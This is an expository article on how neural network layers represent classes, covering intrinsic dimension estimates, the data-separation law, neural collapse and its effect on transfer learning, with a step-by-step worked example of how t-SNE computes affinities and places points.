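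Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud locally, even if it is curved. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle specifies each point, but their participation ratio is 2. Neither measure uses class labels or changes when the layer is rotated.

| Cloud | Participation ratio | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Ten one-hot vectors, equally common | 9 | 0 |
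| Circle | 2 | 1 |
| Two parallel lines, 100 long and 1 apart | 1.0006 | 1 |

The parallel lines are an example of how little we may learn about classes from these numbers. Nearly all the variance runs along the lines, so the participation ratio is almost exactly 1, but the classes are separated in the direction across the lines.

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, estimated intrinsic dimension with a method called TwoNN. For each point $i$ it divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. If the points are spread evenly over a region of dimension $d$, this ratio $\mu$ has density

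$$f(\mu) = d\,\mu^{-(d+1)}, \qquad \mu \ge 1$$

and the maximum-likelihood estimate from $N$ points is

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^N \log \mu_i}$$

In two dimensions, a typical point's second-nearest neighbour is about 41% farther away than its nearest. In 100 dimensions it is only 0.7% farther away, so ratios between the two distances that are close to 1 produce a high estimate of the dimension.

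They applied the method to 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, from the AlexNet, VGG and ResNet families. For each of seven categories, they ran 500 images through each network and averaged the estimates. In the VGG and ResNet networks, the estimate rose to between 100 and 120 about 20–40% of the way through the network, then fell. For the last hidden layer, they used about 2,000 training images from all categories. The estimates ranged from about 12 for the 152-layer ResNet to 25 for AlexNet, although these layers have between 512 and 4,096 units.

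The networks with lower dimension estimates in the last hidden layer also made fewer errors on test images, with a correlation of 0.94. But the networks differ in many other ways, so the low dimension may accompany good performance without causing it. Even the five ResNets, among which the correlation was 0.99, differ in depth.

Two control experiments make it more plausible that the fall in estimated dimension in later layers results from training. In an untrained VGG-16, the estimated dimension hardly changed with depth. In a small network trained on MNIST digits, it rose in the second half of the network when the labels were shuffled but fell when they were correct. The representation in the last hidden layer of a trained VGG-16 appears to be strongly curved, since Ansuini and colleagues needed about 200 principal directions to cover 90% of its variance, while TwoNN estimated its dimension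 at about 18.

The rise in estimated intrinsic dimension in the early layers must come from the estimator. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the true intrinsic dimension can't rise from one layer to the next in standard networks. Their proof covers Lipschitz functions, which can't increase the distance between two points by more than a fixed factor. Linear layers, convolutions, ReLU and pooling are all Lipschitz.

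An experiment by Ansuini and colleagues shows how that can happen. They added a random amount of brightness to each MNIST image, the same for every pixel. This gave the images one more way to vary, but the dimension estimate for the input fell from about 13 to 3 because the brightness stretched the cloud along one direction. In a network trained on these images, the estimate rose in the early layers, which did not happen with the original images. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) makes the same point about stretched data. In convolutional networks trained on its own artificial data, the estimate fell steadily with depth.

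Schulte and Rügamer think the estimates mostly reflect how evenly variance is spread over directions, which the participation ratio also measures. In the language models they studied, the estimates rose and fell with an entropy of the eigenvalues, and they found a similar connection in image networks. This fits poorly with the 2019 results for VGG-16, where the number of principal directions had a similar profile in trained and untrained networks but the TwoNN estimate did not. The two comparisons summarise the eigenvalues differently, so they don't directly contradict each other.

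The shape of the curve is easier to reproduce than its height. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, found a rise and fall with three estimators in four of the same kinds of network. They used image sets provided by the 2019 researchers, so their result tests the estimators more than the data. At the peak, one version of their method gave estimates of 17 to 37 and another gave 115 to 248. The versions differ only in how they treat the average angle between a point's neighbours, and their estimates converge towards the output. An estimate of "about 100 dimensions" in an early layer is therefore unreliable, while the low values near the output depend less on the method.

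### Distributed and clustered at once

A layer can be both distributed and clustered, because "distributed" describes its coordinates and "clustered" describes the distances between its points. Suppose the images in ten classes all land exactly on their one-hot vectors, and those vectors are placed in a 1,000-dimensional space that is then rotated at random. Each class is now a pattern in which nearly all 1,000 units have nonzero values. But each class is still a single point, the ten points are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, and the silhouette score is 1, as before the rotation.

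A local code can also fail to form clusters. Suppose a layer has one unit for cats, one for dogs and one for brightness, which ranges from 0 to 100. Each unit has a clear meaning, and a flat boundary separates the cats from the dogs. But a cat and a dog of equal brightness are only 1.4 apart, while two cats can be as much as 100 apart, so the silhouette score is close to zero.

t-SNE starts from the distances between points, which are the same before and after a rotation. Separate patches of colour in its plot therefore can't show whether the layer's code is local or distributed.

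## How classes separate with depth, and neural collapse

In a trained classifier, images of the same class usually become more alike from one layer to the next, relative to the distances between classes. To measure this, researchers split the spread of a layer's points into two parts. Suppose each of K classes has $n$ images. Let $h_{k,i}$ be the activation vector of image $i$ in class $k$, $\mu_k$ the mean of that class, and $\mu_G$ the mean over all images. The within-class scatter describes how the points vary around their own class means, and the between-class scatter how the class means vary around the overall mean:

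$$\Sigma_W = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{k,i}(h_{k,i}-\mu_k)(h_{k,i}-\mu_k)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}(\mu_k-\mu_G)(\mu_k-\mu_G)^\top$$

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, combine the two matrices into one number, the "separation fuzziness":

$$D = \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{+})$$

The pseudoinverse $\Sigma_B^{+}$ inverts $\Sigma_B$ in the directions in which the class means differ and is zero in all others. In one dimension, $D$ is the variance within classes divided by the variance of the class means. If two classes have means of 0 and 10 and each has a standard deviation of 2, these variances are 4 and 25, so $D$ is 0.16. Halving the standard deviation reduces $D$ to 0.04.

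He and Su found that each layer of a trained network multiplies $D$ by roughly the same factor $\rho$, so that after $l$ layers

$$D_l \approx \rho^{\,l} D_0$$

where $D_0$ is the value for the raw pixels. In a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, $\rho$ was 0.818. $D$ therefore halved about every three and a half layers, and the formula puts it at 2% of its starting value by the penultimate layer. In nine networks of different depths, trained by different methods, the correlation between the layer number and $\log D$ was between −0.997 and −1. Pictures didn't reveal this regularity. When He and Su plotted the two directions of greatest variance in each layer of an 8-layer network, they saw no quantitative pattern.

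They also reported several exceptions. Before training, $D$ may even rise from layer to layer, and in the 20-layer network the pattern began to emerge only after 100 passes over the data. It did not appear without batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's outputs to a standard mean and variance. Residual networks, which add the input of each block of layers to its output, follow the pattern from block to block but not from layer to layer. The language model BERT did not follow it at all, perhaps because its layers represent single tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than whole sentences.

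Adding layers doesn't always increase separation either. On Fashion-MNIST, the 20-layer networks ended with a higher $D$ than the 8-layer ones. He and Su argue that networks that follow the law also generalise better, but their evidence is weak because the two test accuracies they compare, 23.85% and 19.67%, are both so low.

$D$ ignores any spread in directions in which the class means don't differ. For the two parallel lines from earlier, 100 units long and 1 unit apart, all the within-class spread runs along the lines and the means differ only across them. $D$ is therefore 0, its best possible value, although the silhouette score is almost 0, which is poor. Sliding one line lengthwise by 1 unit makes the means differ in both directions and raises $D$ to about 833, although a flat boundary still separates the classes without error. A high $D$ therefore doesn't show that the classes overlap,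 although a low one is good evidence that they are separated.

A cruder ratio, $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B)$, includes the spread in every direction. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves, under certain assumptions, that this ratio falls at least geometrically with depth even in networks made only of linear layers. But He and Su think the nonlinear steps are crucial, because linear layers leave $D$ roughly unchanged. These claims are compatible because the measures differ. A linear layer that stretches the space 100 times across the parallel lines cuts the cruder ratio from 3,333 to 0.33, while $D$ stays at 0. But a linear layer can't make two classes linearly separable if they weren't already, so a fall in the cruder ratio may not mean that the classes are easier for the next layer to separate.

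*Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (2020) describes one way a nonlinear step can help separate classes. Soft-thresholding moves every number towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If a class has mean (5, 0, 0) and one image lands at (5.2, 0.3, −0.4), a threshold of 0.5 moves the image to (4.7, 0, 0). This removes the noise in the last two coordinates and hardly changes the class mean. The paper proves that this works for Gaussian classes if the vectors are sparse enough. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) also looks for computations that provably concentrate and separate classes, starting from networks whose weights implement a prescribed algorithm instead of being learned.

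Training also changes how a network behaves between data points. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) followed straight lines between pairs of inputs and counted how often hidden units switched on or off along them. In networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained to tell malignant from benign cases, training lowered the count by 22–24% for pairs in the same class and raised it by 19% for pairs in different classes. The count fell by only 4% on control lines away from the data. Fewer switches mean the network behaves more like a single linear function between members of a class. These networks are tiny, so the result may not carry over to large image classifiers.

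Some separation between classes arises even without labels. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) trained deep belief networks, which learn to model images without knowing their classes, on MNIST. By the paper's measure, the digit classes became steadily more distinct over tens of layers. A rise in separation with depth can therefore partly reflect groups already present in the images.

### The four properties of neural collapse

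Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that the scatter ratio in the penultimate layer can fall almost to zero when training continues long after the network classifies its training images correctly. They trained 480 networks of three designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image collections, from MNIST to ImageNet, with equal numbers of training images per class. Training lasted 350 passes over the data, or 300 for ImageNet. They counted the late phase of training from when training accuracy reached 99.9% (99.6% for ImageNet), since a few wrong labels can make 100% unattainable.

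Write $m_k = \mu_k - \mu_G$ for the centred mean of class $k$, and $M$ for the matrix with these vectors as columns. Four things happen as training goes on:

1. The points of each class shrink to their mean: $\Sigma_W \to 0$.
2. The centred class means approach equal lengths and equal angles: $\|m_j\| - \|m_k\| \to 0$, and $\cos(m_j, m_k) \to -\frac{1}{K-1}$ for every pair of different classes.
3. The final layer's weights line up with the class means: $\frac{W^\top}{\|W\|_F} - \frac{M}{\|M\|_F} \to 0$, where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.
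4. The predicted class becomes the one with the nearest mean: $\arg\max_k\,(w_k\cdot h + b_k) \to \arg\min_k \|h-\mu_k\|$.

The cosine follows from the centring. The centred means always add up to zero, so if they all have length $r$ and every pair has cosine $c$, then

$$0 = \Big\|\sum_k m_k\Big\|^2 = K r^2 + K(K-1)\,r^2 c$$

and $c = -1/(K-1)$. For three classes, this gives an angle of 120 degrees. For ten classes the cosine is about −0.11 and the angle about 96 degrees, and for 1,000 classes the angle is almost exactly 90 degrees. By the same calculation, any centred means of equal length have an average cosine of $-1/(K-1)$, even if some pairs are much closer than others. An average of −0.11 is therefore no evidence of collapse. Papyan and colleagues also measured how much the cosines varied between pairs, and this variation shrank towards zero.

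Papyan and colleagues prove that, for the classifiers they consider, the last two properties follow from the first two. The link between them is easy to see. Expanding the squared distance to a class mean gives

$$\|h-\mu_k\|^2 = \|h-\mu_G\|^2 - 2\,m_k\cdot(h-\mu_G) + \|m_k\|^2$$

The first term is the same for all classes, and so is the last if the centred means have equal length. The nearest mean therefore belongs to the class with the largest $m_k\cdot(h-\mu_G)$, which is also the class with the largest logit if the weights are proportional to the centred means.

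### One-hot corners in the penultimate layer

The one-hot vectors of ten classes have the same geometry. Their mean has 0.1 in every position, so a centred one-hot vector has one entry of 0.9 and nine of −0.1. Its squared length is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90. The dot product of two different centred vectors is 2 × (−0.09) + 8 × 0.01 = −0.10, so their cosine is −0.10/0.90, or about −0.11. For K classes the dot product is $-1/K$ and the squared length is $(K-1)/K$, so the cosine is again $-1/(K-1)$.

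Two sets of vectors with the same lengths and angles differ only by a rotation or reflection. A fully collapsed penultimate layer is therefore the one-hot corners, rotated, rescaled and shifted by the overall mean. Like the randomly rotated one-hot vectors from earlier, it normally has a distributed code but only one point per class. Real penultimate layers can use most of their units at once. Kornblith and colleagues found that 92.8% of penultimate activations were nonzero in ImageNet networks trained with ordinary softmax cross-entropy, although those networks were far from collapsed.

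The final layer then only has to undo the rotation. Its weights point along the class means, so the logits of a collapsed image of class 1 are

$$z = s\,(0.9, -0.1, \dots, -0.1)$$

for some scale $s$, apart from a constant that softmax ignores. The correct class leads every other class by $s$, so the softmax output is nearly one-hot when $s$ is large. In a collapsed network, the penultimate activations, the logits and the softmax outputs are all versions of the same ten corners.

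In this state all pairs of class means are equally far apart (for ten classes, 1.49 times the length of a centred mean), so the distances between them no longer show which classes look alike. If a plot of a fully collapsed layer puts cats beside dogs, that placement is an artefact of the plotting method.

### Why collapse minimises the loss

A large network can send its training images almost anywhere in the penultimate space. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, therefore drop the earlier layers and let the optimiser choose each penultimate vector freely. They minimise

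$$\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{k,i}\ell(W h_{k,i}+b,\;k) + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|_F^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|H\|_F^2 + \frac{\lambda_b}{2}\|b\|^2$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy and $H$ contains all the penultimate vectors. The penalties stand in for weight decay, the usual practice of penalising large weights.

Any variation within a class increases the total loss here. Suppose two cat images sit at (3, 1) and (3, −1), each with a squared length of 10. Moving both to their mean, (3, 0), reduces each squared length to 9. Their average cross-entropy can't rise, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so the total loss always falls.

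Uneven spacing also raises the loss. When a logit gap $g$ is large, it adds about $e^{-g}$ to the loss. Gaps of 2 and 6 add 0.138 together, but two gaps of 4 add only 0.037. If vector length is limited, a network therefore gets the lowest loss by spreading the gaps evenly. It also helps if the weights for a class point the same way as its vectors, since that gives the highest score for a given length.

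Zhu and colleagues prove that if the classes are equally large and the penultimate layer has at least as many units as there are classes, every global minimum has the collapsed form. If the layer has more units than classes, there are also no other local minima in which training could get stuck. This suggests that collapse shouldn't depend on the training algorithm, and it appeared in their ResNets with all three they tried. They also fixed the final weights at the predicted arrangement from the start and reduced the penultimate layer to one unit per class. These changes cut a ResNet-18's memory use by over 20% without making it generalise worse.

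The weakness of this account is that it involves only the labels, not the images. It therefore predicts collapse even for meaningless labels, and Zhu and colleagues did find collapse in networks trained on random labels. So collapse on the training images is not evidence that a network has learned what cats look like.

Later theory includes parts of the network that this account leaves out. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) analyses training on actual inputs, but only for shallow networks and data whose classes are already well separated. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026), which studies networks that predict numbers instead of classes, cites a proof that collapse is also globally optimal in deep ResNets and transformers with weight decay.

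### How complete the collapse is

The theory and most of the measurements concern training images, and the evidence for held-out images is mixed. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) cites Hui and co-workers, who concluded that collapse occurs only on the training set, and Galanti and co-workers, who found that it extends to test images and even to new classes.

A network that makes test errors cannot have fully collapsed on test images. Papyan and colleagues found that, late in training, networks assigned nearly all test images to the class with the nearest mean. Their VGG network misclassified 11.35% of CIFAR-10 test images, so about that share must have been closer to a wrong class's mean than to their own class's mean. The two research groups may partly disagree about how much shrinkage counts as collapse.

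In *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) trained networks on a series of tasks, keeping a small store of old images to train on alongside the new ones. The stored images collapsed neatly, but other images of the same old classes did not, and the final layer misplaced its boundaries for them. A linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a frozen layer to test what can be read from it, still separated the old classes much better than the network's own output did. Collapse on the stored images made the problem worse, because many different boundaries fit a few tight points equally well.

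Equal spacing also depends on balanced classes. When a class has too few training images, its points gather near the origin and its final-layer weights become nearly the same as those of other rare classes. Lanzillotta and colleagues say this "minority collapse" sets in abruptly below a critical share of the data. They avoided it by sampling old and new tasks equally often. In a dataset with a few common classes and many rare ones, the rare classes may therefore lie close together just because they are rare.

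K equally spaced points need at least $K-1$ dimensions, so the classes can't all be equally spaced if the layer has too few units. A typical ResNet has 2,048 units in its last hidden layer, enough for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and usually has only a few thousand units in that layer. In three dimensions, only four points can be equally spaced. Six points can still be at least 90 degrees apart, along the three axes and their opposites, but opposite points are then 41% farther apart than the others, so it matters which classes are placed opposite each other.

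*On the Importance of Separation and Labelling on the Hypersphere* studies this problem and finds that poorly separated class positions don't necessarily reduce linear separability on average, if the network has enough freedom to preserve the structure of its inputs. In language models, training error also can't reach zero, because the same words can continue in several ways. Lanzillotta and colleagues cite studies that report neural collapse in large language models, but these models have too many tokens for the available dimensions to allow the equal spacing that Papyan and colleagues found.

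### Ten classes under five labels

Even on training images, the variation that remains within a class can have a clear structure. Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels alone. By the usual measures, its representations of the images collapsed to five equally spaced points. But within each merged class, the original classes were still distinguishable. Airplanes, for example, were closer to other airplanes than to dogs, even after 1,000 passes over the data.

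To test how much of the original classes survived, Yang and colleagues split each merged class into two groups using only the activations, by clustering their t-SNE coordinates. They then trained a linear probe with these groups as labels. The probe classified more than 93% of the CIFAR-10 test images into the correct one of the ten original classes, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels. They chose the best match between the groups and the class names, but that can't produce such high accuracy unless the groups correspond to real classes. The accuracy is much stronger evidence than the plots because it doesn't depend on how separate the groups look.

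This is compatible with a scatter ratio near zero. Suppose the five merged classes are 10 units apart, and within one of them the airplanes and dogs form two very tight groups 0.1 apart. The within-class variance is about 0.0025 and the between-class variance is 40, so the cruder scatter ratio is only 0.00006. A flat boundary can still separate the airplanes from the dogs perfectly, and t-SNE can show the gap because it works from near neighbours.

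Early in training, the activations formed ten groups that matched the original classes, and the pairs moved together only later. When Yang and colleagues instead split each class at random, giving 20 labels, the network again formed ten groups first, and traces of them remained at the end of training.

How far apart classes stay after being merged under one label depends on how different they look. With the official groupings of CIFAR-100, which put five similar classes under each of 20 labels, bicycles and motorcycles mixed together but stayed apart from buses and trains. Yang and colleagues found the hidden structure in ResNets and DenseNets but not in VGG networks, so it also depends on the design of the network.

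### When more separation is worse

Papyan and colleagues report that test accuracy improved late in training in 18 of 21 combinations of network and dataset. The median change was 0.35 percentage points. Collapse may not be the cause, since they also lowered the learning rate during training, and accuracy fell by 2.66 points for a DenseNet on ImageNet. Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2023), in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation*, argue that too much class separation can lead to overfitting and that good generalisation needs some entanglement between classes.

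The cost is clearer when someone reuses a network for other classes. Kornblith and colleagues measured class separation in the penultimate layer as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between images of the same class, and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all pairs of images. A fully collapsed layer has $R^2 = 1$. They then froze ImageNet networks and trained linear classifiers on the penultimate layer to recognise new kinds of images. The table shows four of the nine losses they compared. Cosine softmax computes logits from the angles between activations and weights, ignoring their lengths.

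| Training loss | ImageNet accuracy | $R^2$ | Accuracy on dishes of food | Accuracy on car models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 74.6% | 60.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 72.7% | 54.8% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 62.0% | 36.7% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 39.8% | 15.3% |

Across all nine losses, the rank correlation between $R^2$ and the average accuracy on new tasks was −0.93. The losses differ in other ways, so a test within a single loss is more convincing. Raising the temperature of cosine softmax from 0.05 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6% but increased $R^2$ from 0.634 to 0.770, and accuracy at identifying car models fell from 38.6% to 25.7%. A likely reason is that shrinking a class removes differences that are irrelevant to the old labels but necessary for the new ones, such as the shape of a car's headlights.

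The table also shows that an ordinary classifier can be far from collapse, since the networks trained with softmax cross-entropy had an $R^2$ of only 0.349, even on their own training images. Their class separation peaked early in training and then fell, so training with this loss for a normal length of time doesn't always produce collapse.

Greater class separation helps when the classes stay the same. When Kornblith and colleagues discarded the final layers of their ImageNet networks and relearned them from 40,000 images, the networks with greater class separation did better. The choice of loss mattered little when they let every layer adapt to the new task, with an average accuracy of 86.2% for softmax cross-entropy and 85.6% for squared error.

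## How t-SNE places points

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, gives every pair of activation vectors an affinity, a weight that is high for near neighbours and almost zero for distant points. It also gives every pair of dots on the plot an affinity, by a slightly different rule. It then moves the dots until the two sets of affinities match as well as they can. In *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) argued that, for data on a curved surface in many dimensions, it is usually more important to keep very similar points close together than to keep dissimilar ones far apart.

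Four points, A, B, C and D, are enough to illustrate the whole calculation. A and B are 1 apart, C and D are 1 apart, and every other pair is 10 apart. These distances require three dimensions, so no flat drawing can reproduce them all.

### Neighbours in the activation space

The affinity from point $i$ to point $j$ is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

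Here $d_{ij}$ is the straight-line distance between the activation vectors of images $i$ and $j$, and $\sigma_i$ is the width of a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on the vector of image $i$. The sum runs over all the other points, so the affinities from any one point add up to 1. A point's affinity to itself is zero.

The user doesn't choose the widths directly. Instead, the user chooses one perplexity for the whole plot, and the program finds the width for each point that produces it:

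$$\text{Perp}(P_i) = 2^{H(P_i)}, \qquad H(P_i) = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

$P_i$ is the list of affinities from point $i$, and $H$ is its entropy in bits. If $k$ neighbours have equal affinity and all other points have none, the perplexity is exactly $k$, so it works as a smooth count of neighbours. A wider Gaussian gives a higher perplexity, so the program can find the right width by trying a value and then going up or down. These are some widths it might try for point A:

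| $\sigma_A$ | Affinity from A to B | Affinity from A to C, and to D | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.00 |
| 4.17 | 0.896 | 0.052 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.784 | 0.108 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 0.451 | 0.275 | 2.91 |

For a perplexity of 1.5, the program would choose a width of 4.17. With $n$ points, the perplexity must lie between 1 and $n-1$ (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025, *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*). At the maximum of 3 for these four points, every affinity must be 1/3, so the affinities no longer distinguish the two pairs, even before t-SNE draws the plot. Larger samples have a milder version of this problem. A class with 20 images in the sample can't supply 50 neighbours, so at a perplexity of 50 some of the affinity has to go to images of other classes.

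In the earlier example of two classes on parallel lines, 100 units long and 1 unit apart, perplexity affects how much of a point's affinity goes to the other class. With 1,000 points on each line, a perplexity of 5 gives a point in the middle of a line a width of about 0.14, and practically all its affinity goes to its own class. A perplexity of 30 gives it a width of about 0.5, and about 13% of its affinity goes to the other class.

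Van der Maaten and Hinton described an earlier version of the method as fairly robust to changes in perplexity, with typical values between 5 and 50, but *Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) warns that t-SNE can be very sensitive to perplexity and can create spurious clusters. Both can be right, depending on the data. Perplexity hardly matters if the gap between two classes is much wider than any of these neighbourhoods, but it does matter for the parallel lines.

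Because each point has its own width, the method adapts to local density. Suppose two classes have the same arrangement, but one is ten times more spread out. Suppose also that both are too far from other classes for their points to have neighbours outside their own class. The widths in the looser class are ten times larger, which cancels the difference in distances, so the affinities are identical. Even moving the two pairs in the example from 10 to 1,000 apart would leave the affinities at 0.896 and 0.052, because the width would grow to about 419.

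Affinities can be lopsided. The nearest neighbours of an outlier may be in a dense group whose members all have much closer neighbours of their own. t-SNE therefore averages the two directions:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

Dividing by $n$ makes the affinities of all ordered pairs add up to 1. An outlier still has a total affinity of at least $1/(2n)$, so its position affects the result. In the example, $p_{AB}$ is (0.896 + 0.896)/8, or 0.224, and $p_{AC}$ is (0.052 + 0.052)/8, or 0.013.

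Computing every affinity is slow for large samples, so modern programs compute only some of them. *How t-SNE works*, the guide to the openTSNE program, recommends computing affinities only for each point's nearest neighbours, three times as many as the perplexity, or 90 neighbours at a perplexity of 30. An image just outside this set then usually has an affinity of zero, the same as one at the far end of the cloud.

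### Neighbours on the plot

A plane has too little room to preserve the neighbourhoods of points in a high-dimensional space. Suppose points are spread evenly in ten dimensions, roughly the number that van der Maaten and Hinton give for handwritten digits. Doubling the radius around a point multiplies the volume by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, so if 10 points lie within a distance of 1, about 10,000 more lie between 1 and 2. On a plane, doubling the radius multiplies the area by only 4, so at the same density most of those 10,000 points have to be placed much too far away.

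Van der Maaten and Hinton call this the crowding problem. It spoiled the plots of the earlier method, SNE, which used Gaussians on the plot as well as in the data. Each dot that was too far out pulled only weakly on the dot in the middle, but the many weak pulls combined to crush the dots together and close the gaps between groups.

t-SNE replaces the Gaussian on the plot with a curve that falls more slowly, the Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom. If dots $i$ and $j$ are $r_{ij}$ apart, the curve gives them a weight $w_{ij}$, and dividing by the total of all weights gives their affinity:

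$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+r_{ij}^2}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq l} w_{kl}}$$

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different dots. Because of the heavy tail, two points a moderate distance apart in the data can be much farther apart on the plot without a strong pull between their dots.

In the example, $p_{AB}$ is about 17 times $p_{AC}$. Suppose dots A and B share one spot and dots C and D share another. With a Gaussian, $e^{-r^2}$, the plot reproduces this ratio if the spots are 1.69 apart. With the heavy-tailed curve, they have to be 4.03 apart, more than twice as far for the same data.

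All the affinities then match exactly, so this is the best plot possible. Points that are 1 apart in the data are 0 apart in the plot, and points that are 10 apart in the data are 4.03 apart in the plot.

For real data an exact match is usually impossible, and t-SNE minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of affinities:

$$C = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

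This cost is zero if every $q_{ij}$ equals $p_{ij}$, and positive otherwise. It penalises separating neighbours more than putting distant points together. If neighbours end up far apart in the plot, $p_{ij}$ is large and $q_{ij}$ is small, so the logarithm is large and has a large weight. If points that are far apart in the data end up close together in the plot, $p_{ij}$ is small, so their own term has little effect on the cost. The only penalty is indirect, because the $q_{ij}$ must add up to 1 and larger values for these pairs leave less for real neighbours.

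If all four dots are on one spot, every $q_{ij}$ is 1/12 and the loss is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If A is placed with C and B with D, with the two spots 4.03 apart, the loss is 2.40. Separating neighbours therefore gives more than three times the loss of failing to separate points that aren't neighbours.

### Moving the dots

t-SNE starts with the dots in a tiny random cloud around the centre of the plot and improves their positions by gradient descent, the same general procedure that trains neural networks. The slope of the cost with respect to $y_i$, the position of dot $i$, is

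$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_j w_{ij}\,(p_{ij}-q_{ij})(y_i-y_j)$$

Each term acts like a spring between two dots. It pulls them together when $p_{ij}$ is larger than $q_{ij}$, because the dots are then too far apart for their affinity in the data, and pushes them apart when $p_{ij}$ is smaller.

Suppose the four dots are at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, with A at (0, 0), B at (0, 1), C at (1, 0) and D at (1, 1). The springs are then:

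| Pairs | Distance in the data | $p_{ij}$ | Distance on the plot | $q_{ij}$ | $p_{ij}-q_{ij}$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B, C–D | 1 | 0.224 | 1 | 0.094 | +0.130 | pull |
| A–C, B–D | 10 | 0.013 | 1 | 0.094 | −0.081 | push |
| A–D, B–C | 10 | 0.013 | 1.41 | 0.063 | −0.050 | push |

Adding up the terms for A gives a slope of (0.23, −0.19). One step against the slope moves A to (−0.23, 0.19), which is closer to B and farther from C and D. The other dots make mirror-image moves. After this step, A and B are 0.61 apart instead of 1, A and C are 1.46 apart, and the cost has fallen from 0.60 to 0.29.

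The full update also includes momentum, a share of the previous step:

$$y_i^{(t)} = y_i^{(t-1)} - \eta\,\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} + \alpha\left(y_i^{(t-1)}-y_i^{(t-2)}\right)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the momentum. The 2008 paper prints a plus sign before $\eta$, but it should be a minus sign, because the dots have to move against the slope to lower the cost. The step above used $\eta = 1$ and no momentum. Real plots need a much larger learning rate, because thousands of points share a total affinity of 1, so the force between any two is weak. Poličar, Stražar and Zupan (2024), in *openTSNE*, set the learning rate to the number of points divided by the exaggeration factor, which is usually 12. For 6,000 images, this gives a rate of 500.

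That factor comes from early exaggeration, in which the program multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by a constant at the start of the run. Van der Maaten and Hinton used a factor of 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps, while openTSNE's guide describes 250 such steps as typical. On the square above, a factor of 4 raises the pull between A and B from 0.130 to 0.802 and cuts the push between A and C from 0.081 to 0.042. True neighbours therefore form tight clumps early, and the empty space between them lets the clumps move past one another.

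Without this phase, the dots of one cluster may gather in several separate places because dots from other clusters block them from coming together. A single class can therefore appear in several patches because of the optimisation rather than the data. Proofs that t-SNE recovers well-separated clusters also often rely on this phase.

### Labels, axes and starting positions

None of these formulas contains a class label. Van der Maaten and Hinton used the labels only to colour the dots after t-SNE had placed them. When they plotted 6,000 MNIST digits from the raw pixels, the classes were almost perfectly separate, although no classifier was involved. In a second plot, which used all 60,000 training digits to calculate the affinities, they predicted each digit's class from its nearest neighbour in the plot. The error was 5.13%, compared with 5.75% when they used the nearest neighbour in the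 original 784 dimensions. By this test, moving to two dimensions had not mixed up the classes.

Hidden-layer plots are different because the classifier was trained on the labels. For a network that has collapsed on random labels, like those of Zhu and colleagues, t-SNE would probably show neat patches of colour unrelated to what is in the images.

The axes of the plot have no meaning. The loss depends only on distances between dots, so rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole plot leaves it unchanged. An image's position on the far right doesn't mean it has more of some property than an image on the left.

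Different random starts can also produce different arrangements of the groups, because the cost function has many local minima and gradient descent stops in one of them. Computo's *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2023), a reworked edition of the original paper, acknowledges this but reports that the quality of the solutions varied little from run to run. This supports trusting the neighbourhoods more than the overall layout. If cats have no affinity to either dogs or trucks, the cost may be almost the same whichever group ends up next to the cats.

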